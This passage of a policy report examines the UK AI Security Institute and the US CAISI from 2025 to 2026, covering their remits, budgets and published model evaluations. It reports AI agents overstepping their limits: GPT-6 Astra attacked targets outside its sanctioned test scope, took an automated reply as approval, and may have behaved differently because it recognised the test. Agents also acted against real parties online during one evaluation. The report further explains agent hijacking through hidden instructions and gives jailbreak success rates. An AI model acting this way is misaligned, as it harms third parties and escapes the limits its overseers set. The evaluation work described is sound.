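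That last finding held for about a month. Anthropic gave the institute a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model), and in May the institute reported that this version had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. A foreign official who had only the April report would have had outdated information, even though the model's name was the same. Repeated testing is therefore nearly as important as the first test, and no outside government can arrange it for itself.

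### The evaluations of GPT-6 Astra

The institute published two very different evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026. The one published on 28 September examined the model's conduct. Testers gave it a simulated security exercise with a defined scope and recorded whether it attacked anything outside that scope. They ran the test before the model's public release, with its cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, switched off.

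*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people depend on) in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. When the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still sometimes attacked simulated targets elsewhere. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

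This test's main weakness is that the model may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result. The institute concluded only that similar behaviour outside a simulation was possible. Still, the test studied a model exceeding its instructions, which falls under loss of control in the 2023 remit. This suggests that the change to "security" had not reduced the institute's work to criminals and hostile states.

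The evaluation published on 1 December measured capability. The institute had spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Each model's only objective was to gain administrative control of the research network, and the testers gave it no login details.

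GPT-6.2 Astra solved the institute's hardened cyber range in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

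These results are statistically much firmer than the 3 out of 10 for Mythos Preview. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in 12 out of 12 independent runs. The doubts are about the set-up. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most real organisations.

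The closer links with security agencies were visibly useful when the NCSC published advice alongside the results. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still urged organisations to take offline any systems they cannot patch or monitor, and to fix vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Any government can pass this advice on to its own hospitals and banks without understanding the test behind it.

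In 2026 the institute also reported a failure of its own. During a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the challenge's 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI said it had contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and later published an investigation into the model's behaviour and an account of the security changes it had made. The incident counts against the institute's controls, but its openness about what happened counts in its favour and is some evidence that the government's partnership with Anthropic had not made the testers protective of the company.

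### Budget and staff

The institute's budget is hard to compare over time because the published figures cover different periods. Its predecessor, the taskforce, had £100 million in 2023. The government allocated £66 million for the financial year that began in April 2025, according to ZDNet Korea's *英 정부, AI 보안연구소에 '1천200억원' 쏟았다…한국은?*. Mint's *AI oversight*, from September 2026, gives the same annual figure and adds that the institute received £240 million in 2025. That sum is more than three and a half times the annual budget, so it presumably covers several years. The New York Times report of May 2026 mentions £360 million of government backing without giving a period.

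Just before the budget of 28 October 2026, ministers announced an additional £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The article does not say how many years the £120 million covers, so it cannot be added to the £66 million to give an annual budget.

The staff figures do not show clear growth. ZDNet Korea reports 130 staff at the end of 2024, including 60 researchers. The New York Times reports roughly 100 employees in spring 2026. The institute may have shrunk, or the two figures may cover different groups. The number of researchers did rise before the renaming, from 23 in February 2024 to more than 30 that May and 60 by the end of the year.

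Estimates of the gap with the US centre vary more than the underlying facts. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The British £66 million a year is about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, where £120 million is $161 million.

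The difference lies in the American total. Congress appropriated $10 million for the centre in 2026. It also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government systems. Transformer adds half of the loan to the appropriation to get $15 million, which makes the British budget of $89 million 5.9 times as large. Using the appropriation alone gives a ratio of 8.9, close to the Associated Press figure. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the American budget lower still, at roughly one-tenth of the British one.

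Six is the better figure for comparing what the two bodies can spend this year. The appropriation is a better guide to continuity, because the loan runs out after two years. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that the US centre would need at least $84 million a year, close to what Britain already spends, to carry out the AI readiness tasks that the Trump administration has given it.

### Whether the narrower remit was worth it

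Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute made the main criticism on the day of the renaming. He told Fortune that bias, discrimination and privacy harms were already well established, and that the government risked failing to address a range of harms it had promised to tackle through the institute. He also thought it was unclear whether ministers still had a plan for them. Kyle later named two programmes in a letter, which answers part of the criticism but not the objection that people suffer from biased systems today, while the worst outcomes on the security list have not happened.

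The case for the new remit is that a focus on security brought the institute money, staff and access that a broader body would not have had. The evidence is strongest for money. When ministers announced the £120 million, they spoke of cyber, biological and "emerging AI-enabled threats", which would probably persuade a finance ministry more easily than a study of biased outputs. But the previous government had already offered to maintain the taskforce's level of funding until the end of the decade, so nobody can say how much the new name added. The published staff numbers do not support the argument.

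The institute already had access to models before it was renamed, and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 ahead of their release. Its standing with the companies has grown since. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents on their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. Companies have an obvious reason to give access to testers who find flaws they can fix. The institute's ties to the intelligence world may also have helped. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director.

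The government could have had these advantages without excluding bias from the institute's work. With £66 million a year, the institute could have kept a few people on the subject and still spent nearly everything on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The exclusion looks more like a political signal than a way of saving money. Meyer thought it was part of an effort to fall into line with President Trump. The timing makes that plausible, but no published document confirms it.

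States that relied on the institute for warnings about dangerous capabilities are better off since the change, because they now get more published evaluations than in 2024 and sometimes get them sooner. A state that had hoped for tests of how frontier models treat its minorities has to look elsewhere. Soon after the renaming, Thian asked in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* what would happen to cross-border work such as the agreement Singapore and Britain signed in November 2024, which covered safety testing throughout a product's life. The renaming documents did not mention it.

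The institute still cannot compel any company to hand over a model, and in September 2025 it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". It had agreements with both companies and with others by April 2026, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Either company could stop cooperating. The US government could also obstruct this cooperation, as it showed in 2026 when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Britain is therefore something of a relying state itself, because the models its institute most needs to test belong to US companies.

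## The US conversion to CAISI in 2025 and its first published evaluations

The US centre spent the first five months of 2025 without a clear mandate. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January, its director left in February, and its staff waited to hear whether they would lose their jobs. On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the centre would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it six tasks, including opposing foreign regulation of American technology. The centre continued to test American models, but the detailed evaluations it published after the conversion were of Chinese ones.

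### January to June 2025

Trump repealed President Biden's 2023 order within hours of taking office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The repeal ended the requirement that companies share safety data on their most advanced systems with the federal government. The order had never mentioned the centre, so the repeal left the Commerce Department free to keep it, close it, or give it different work.

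Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, left on 5 February, a year after her appointment (Insurance Journal, 2025). The South China Morning Post's *Head of US AI Safety Institute to leave as Trump shifts course* (2025) called her "a face of US AI policy on the world stage". Senior officials often leave when the presidency changes hands, so her departure is weak evidence of the government's plans, but it left foreign institutes without a familiar counterpart in Washington.

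Two weeks later, NIST employees were expecting mass dismissals. The government was targeting probationary staff, who are mostly recent hires. Most of the centre's staff were on probation because the centre was so new, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). Press coverage quoted in the forum post *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports* put the expected losses at 497 posts across NIST, some in semiconductor programmes.

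The threat alarmed people who worked with the centre. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune that eliminating it would do nothing to make American companies more competitive. But NIST and the Commerce Department had not commented when Fortune published, and another critic described the cuts as not yet confirmed. These reports do not show how many people the centre lost, but it kept or later hired enough specialists to compare seven models on 19 benchmarks by September.

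NIST also rewrote the agreement for the centre's outside scientific partners. The new version dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them, according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST asked partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", and removed the passages about labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from.

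This agreement covered outside partners and did not apply to the centre's own testers. It was still a sharp change of direction on synthetic content, since only a few months earlier the US had chaired the San Francisco meeting that raised money for research on it. British ministers told their institute not to focus on bias, while the US government dropped fairness but kept an interest in political slant.

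### Lutnick's statement

Lutnick set out the new mandate in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre had no power to regulate anyone, so the complaint described it poorly.

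His first task for the centre was to help write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. This was fairly close to its old work. Biden's order had also asked NIST for guidelines, although on "safe" development as well as security.

The centre would also make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick did not define "demonstrable", but the word probably favours dangers that testers can already show in an experiment over more speculative ones, such as a model escaping human control. The national security memorandum of October 2024 had listed autonomous behaviour among the things to test. Lutnick did not mention autonomous behaviour,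 discrimination, privacy or freedom of expression. Since he wrote "such as", the centre could presumably still test for other dangers, but it had no instruction to do so.

Two more tasks concerned foreign AI. The centre would assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign models and the state of international competition. It would also look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control a system or change its behaviour. The centre had to look for political influence and hidden behaviour only in adversaries' systems, but a government choosing between an American and a Chinese model for its tax office would want both models checked.

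The centre's fifth task was to coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. Little of this was new, since the centre had already announced a taskforce of American agencies in November 2024.

### The task of opposing foreign rules

The last task Lutnick gave the centre was to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It would also work with another part of NIST to ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". Vance had made the same complaint about foreign regulation in a speech in Paris four months earlier, but Lutnick made guarding against it a job for the people who test the models.

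Suppose a state that relies on the US centre is drafting a law that lets hospitals use an AI system only if it resists attempts to hijack it. Its health ministry has no testers, so it asks the centre how American models perform. A poor result would be good evidence for the law. But if the US government considers the law burdensome, the centre is supposed to help prevent it. The centre could do so without falsifying anything. It could leave a test undone or keep the result private, and the ministry could not distinguish either from a clean result.

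International standards create a similar difficulty. A state without specialists is likely to copy an international standard into its own rules because it cannot easily write a better one. If the centre succeeds, that standard will reflect American preferences, and the state may have no independent body to tell it what the standard leaves out.

The Commerce Department created a conflict of interest by giving the lobbying to its testers, which it could easily have avoided because it has plenty of other officials who could do the work. But governments routinely argue for their own companies abroad, and a national standards agency naturally takes part in setting international standards. Lutnick did not tell the centre to alter its findings, and no public evidence shows that it has changed one to defeat a foreign law.

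A week after the announcement, NIST's acting director presented the conversion to the agency's advisory committee in *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025). His slide described the centre as industry's main contact for testing and noted that it would stay within NIST. It did not mention the part of the mandate on foreign regulation, though he may only have been short of space.

### The AI Action Plan

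In July 2025 the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gave the centre a more specific assignment. The centre was to research frontier models from China and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of their alignment with "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", in the passage quoted by Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China. When NIST later described this assignment, it left out "as appropriate", which made publication sound like a duty, although the original wording lets the government decide each time.

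Under the same part of the plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Any government that had used the guide in its own rules would have to choose between the old text and the new one.

The plan also contained work that could help other countries. Curl's list of the plan's tasks by agency includes guidelines from the centre to help federal agencies run their own evaluations. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* describes these as part of a wider effort that includes new facilities for trying out AI systems. Foreign ministries could use published guidelines just as easily as American agencies could. The list also includes an instruction to consider formal guidelines for evaluating deepfakes, so the government had not lost all interest in synthetic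 content.

American models were still to be tested for national security risks. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* quotes the reasoning that the risks in American models "are likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". This is a good reason to test American models thoroughly but not to publish the results, because a government that wants advance notice of its adversaries' abilities gains little by sharing what it learns.

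### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

On 30 September 2025, the centre published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), no government agency had previously published a comprehensive assessment of DeepSeek against the leading American models.

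The 19 benchmarks included public tests of software repair, scientific knowledge and competition mathematics, and private tests the centre had built with universities and other agencies. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* notes that DeepSeek had released a newer model, V3.2, the same week, so the report was already slightly out of date.

The best American model outperformed DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model, which Axios identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. CAISI matched the models by performance rather than size, as iHLS notes, which is reasonable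 because buyers pay for completed work.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely than the American frontier models tested to follow those instructions and abandon the user's task. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. NIST's summary gives the ratio but not the two rates, which a buyer would need because 12 times could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

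When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The centre asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. NIST also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, which helps explain why it tested them.

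Lutnick said in the announcement that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". For every other country, foreign AI includes American models. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the report would win support for a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices.

### Later evaluations of Chinese models

The centre had published at least four more evaluations of Chinese models by the end of July 2026, and their scope varied considerably.

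| Models | Published | Capability | Security and safeguards | Cost | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every test | Far easier to hijack and jailbreak | A US model was 35% cheaper | Four times as many party narratives |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek V3.1 | No results | No results | Heavy censorship in Chinese, little in other languages |
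| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind | No results | Cheaper than a US model on 5 of 7 tests | No results |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to a US model about six months older | Mixed | No results | No results |
| Kimi K3, with the UK institute | July 2026 | Cyber only: well behind the leading US models | Did not refuse to develop exploits | No results | No results |

The December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the most useful of these on political content. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. This gives a ministry in Mexico or Egypt some information about its own likely use of the model, which the DeepSeek report did not. Kimi K2 Thinking also beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, 93.1% to 91.8%,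 but scored only 40% on a set of cyber challenges where GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, the centre combined nine benchmarks into a single measure of ability. It used item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of the questions together. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a higher chance if the task is easier.

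The centre then reported the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, according to CAISI (2026). The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

A single score doesn't show how much the gap between two models can vary by subject. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of the cyber challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. A school system and a cyber agency should therefore draw different conclusions from the same report.

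DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. For buyers without their own testers, this is probably the most valuable kind of finding, because it corrects a company's claims about its own product.

The assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the most detailed on security. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against the model, and it seemed more resistant than other open-weight models, though less so than closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused to help with ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also warns that someone who runs any open-weight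 model on their own machine can remove its safeguards.

The Kimi K3 evaluation reached foreign governments faster. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their joint findings on 23 July, four days before that deadline. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in "The Last Ones", the UK institute's simulated company network, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A government could reasonably conclude that anyone could soon download a model that can sometimes break into a small, badly defended network.

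None of the three evaluations published in 2026 included results on political content, even though the White House's Action Plan had specifically assigned that subject. In August, Khanna asked Lutnick why the centre had reportedly stopped publishing these results. Results on hacking may well be more urgent, but the change shows how quickly the centre's coverage can shrink, even on an assigned subject.

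### Public reports on American models

Since its conversion, the centre does not seem to have published a report on any American model comparable to the 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had still completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models. Developers often gave the centre versions with weaker safeguards or none, so many of these evaluations were presumably of American models.

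The public learned about this work mostly in general terms. OpenAI wrote that the centre had tested its models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year, and that in July 2025 the two had worked together to find security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its users. The centre's announcement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, presents the collaboration as a way to protect American companies from attackers. Fixing flaws helps users everywhere, whether or not their governments hear about it, but a government that wants to compare products needs to see the test results.

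Some of the difference has an innocent explanation. The centre can download and test a Chinese open-weight model without asking anyone, but it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased American model, and the developer may agree only if the results stay private. Publishing detailed findings about weak safeguards could also help criminals.

These reasons do not fully explain this, because the centre has published results for American models for comparison with Chinese ones. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes scores for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off. On a test of building software exploits, Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the available points and GLM-5.2 earned 21.4%. Since the centre published Mythos Preview's score in a report about a Chinese company, secrecy alone cannot explain why it did not publish a report about the American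 model.

A state that relies on CAISI can learn a fair amount about American models' capabilities from these comparison scores. It will learn less about their political content, because CAISI chose questions about China and did not test whether American models repeat American official views. It also has to wait for scores until there is a Chinese model for CAISI to compare with American ones.

### Criticisms of the evaluations

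In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, a developer who makes open models with their refusals removed, called the DeepSeek report "a political hit piece disguised as science". He objected that nobody outside the centre could reproduce its private benchmarks, that it had left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, and that it had not tested American models for American bias. He also accused it of confusing DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, with the downloadable model, which does not when run locally.

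Hartford is right that these are different risks and that the report contained no evidence of a backdoor. He suggests that readers run the model themselves and check that it sends nothing over the network. That would address the fear that the model itself is spying, but it would not prevent hijacking. A locally run agent with access to its user's passwords and the internet can still read a malicious email and hand the passwords over.

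His complaint about missing comparisons is partly fair. The centre included one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, but one model is not enough to separate the effects of being Chinese from the effects of being open. The GLM-5.2 results strengthen the point, because this later Chinese open model resisted hijacking fairly well. DeepSeek's weakness in 2025 was therefore a poor guide to Chinese models in general.

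The testing for political bias was one-sided because the government, in Lutnick's statement and the Action Plan, had asked the centre to look for the influence of adversaries. The results on Chinese censorship can be accurate and still give a foreign reader only half of the comparison she needs.

Critics of the V4 Pro evaluation also concentrated on the closed tests. takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), a Russian-language article, argued that the gap was widest on the two closed benchmarks and that nobody could check them. GPT-5.5 did lead by 34 percentage points on the centre's private software test and by 33 on the semi-private reasoning test, but the widest gap, 39 points, was on a set of cyber challenges that the centre describes as public. The centre estimated V4 Pro's score on that set from part of it. On the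 other six tests the lead was seven points or less.

Closed tests are also a sensible precaution, because a model may have seen public test questions in training and score well without being able to do similar work elsewhere. The centre can prevent that by keeping some questions private, but outsiders then have to trust the centre. A state that already doubts the centre's independence has some reason to give more weight to the public tests.

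The Decoder wrote in *China is falling behind in the AI race* that the centre "likely has its own political agenda", and contrasted the widening gap the centre reported with a fairly steady gap in an index from the company Artificial Analysis. The two accounts differ less than they appear to, because the centre's own text describes a lead of roughly eight months over time, and a constant lead in months can become a larger gap in points when progress speeds up.

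### The defence of the tests

The best evidence for the centre's technical honesty is that it published results that did not suit its government. In September 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. Seven months later, it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Critics were suspicious because only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, had passed the filter for this comparison. One model is weak evidence for any conclusion about costs, but the filter did not produce a result that favoured the American model.

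The testers also took ordinary steps to make the evaluations fair. They chose the overall set of V4 Pro benchmarks in advance, so they could not pick the ones where it did badly. They reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test to check that they had set the model up properly. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, they used the prompt Z.ai recommends, without which its scores would have been 5 to 10% lower.

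The centre judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to be similar to those of an American model released four months earlier. The UK institute's own tests found a similar lag that same month. The two bodies work closely together, so the UK result is not fully independent confirmation, but the UK institute has its own staff and reports to a different government.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, defended the centre's publications after reports in June 2026 that the government had told it to stop releasing them. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help researchers throughout the field, and that the work on DeepSeek lets businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". His argument applies equally outside the US, since a hospital in Kenya could use the hijacking results just as a company in North Carolina could when deciding whether to let an AI agent read its email.

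Buyers should still check that the tests match what they plan to buy. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that results might differ on Z.ai's online service. This difference matters most for security and safeguards, because a company can add its own filters to an online service.

### A new name or new priorities

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the conversion as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). This was a reasonable view in June 2025. The centre had survived the threats of February, stayed at NIST, continued to make voluntary agreements with companies, and still had instructions to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

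Carvao (2025), writing a month later, thought the "one-letter shift" from AISI to CAISI marked a change from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. The centre's published work mostly supports him. In 2024 it wrote joint reports about what American models could do and how easily people could misuse them, while after the conversion it wrote about how far behind China was.

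The two views are compatible if Carson was talking about the tests and Carvao about their purpose. But the centre also renegotiated its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026, NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its consortium of outside partners, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In the same overhaul, NIST restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security.

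For states that rely on CAISI, its change of purpose matters more than the continuity of its tests. American officials can ask the centre for unpublished results, but foreign officials usually have only what it publishes on its website. Since June 2025, the website has been a good source on the weaknesses of Chinese models but a poor one on those of the American models that the US government wants other countries to buy.

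## The US centre in 2026: halted reports, new directors and White House control

The US centre had at least three heads in 2026, and from the summer it had no permanent one. In June, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, just as a new executive order put security agencies in charge of the main decisions about testing. In the autumn the centre took its third name, and the White House reportedly began to supervise its staff more directly. Official documents establish the order's contents and the reason for the name change, but most of the evidence about the halt and White House control comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

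### Two directors in one month

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026. The White House removed him after four days, according to Transformer, which attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. A Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reports instead that the White House abruptly asked him to resign. It cites unnamed officials who thought the government's feud with Anthropic was the reason.

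The government changed its mind about Burns within four days, which suggests that someone more powerful than the people who chose him objected. He would have been testing the models of his former employer and its rivals, which was a reasonable argument against appointing him, but the government knew where he had worked when it hired him.

Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, took over the same month.

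### The May agreements and their disappearance

On 5 May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. With its existing OpenAI and Anthropic agreements, it could now expect access to unreleased models from five large developers. The new agreements allowed testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies could take part, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Fall said the agreements would help the centre expand its work "in the public interest".

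Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website later that month without explanation. On 4 June, NIST's list of the centre's updates began with the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation of 1 May, and the newer agreements were missing. The reason for the removal is not well documented. The unnamed sources in Hindustan Times said White House officials had ordered it while they finished the executive order.

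Removing the page probably did not cancel the agreements. When the centre changed directors again that summer, the Indian newspaper Financial Express still listed all five companies among those working with the centre. But a state that relied on the centre and checked its updates in June would not have learned that three more companies had agreed to testing.

### How many evaluations were public

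In the same announcement, the centre said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Before the halt in June, it had published at least five reports on particular models. Two were joint reports with the UK institute in 2024, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and the V3.1 family, Kimi K2 Thinking, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Five reports would be slightly under one in eight of the evaluations.

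The published share may be even lower. NIST's wording suggests that the centre carried out the 40 evaluations under agreements with developers, and the centre has announced no agreement with DeepSeek or Moonshot. If the total excludes the Chinese models, the public had seen two of more than 40 evaluations, or under 5%. Both figures are approximate, since the centre did not define an evaluation and one report can cover several models.

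So the centre was keeping most of its findings private well before anyone told it to stop publishing, and the halt put even its reports on Chinese models in doubt.

### What the June order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about protecting government computers and critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Section 3 creates a new system for testing models and gave three departments 60 days to design it: the Treasury, the defence department acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

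Under the order, officials use classified benchmarks to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed it and is therefore a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

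Companies do not have to take part. The order says that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

| Decision | Who makes it | The centre's part |
|---|---|---|
| How to benchmark models and where to set the threshold | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | They must consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST |
| Whether a model is a covered frontier model | The director of the NSA | None stated |
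| How developers give the government access | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | They must consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST |
| Which partners get early access | The developer and the government | None stated |
| Whether to release the model | The developer | None |

The order does not name the centre, which Lutnick had made the companies' main contact for testing a year earlier. Under the order, the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, would decide which models were dangerous enough to need special treatment. The officials the director must consult first include the national cyber director and the White House science adviser, but nobody from the Commerce Department.

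It makes sense to involve the NSA because it knows more about real cyberattacks than a small civilian office can, and because some of the tests will depend on attack methods that no government would publish. Transformer reported in July that the centre was still expected to have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards.

The arrangement is much less useful to a relying state. Officials may share the classified assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but the order does not mention foreign governments. A close intelligence ally might learn the results through its existing contacts with the NSA, but most relying states have no such contacts. The benchmarks also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but very helpful for making a pathogen could fall below the threshold.

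The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, also warns that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The order provided no new funding. The briefing adds that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

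### The halt to public reports

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The sources, identified only as people familiar with the matter, described a struggle inside the government. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security to count for more when models are evaluated. Some other officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order had given a new group the work the centre was already doing.

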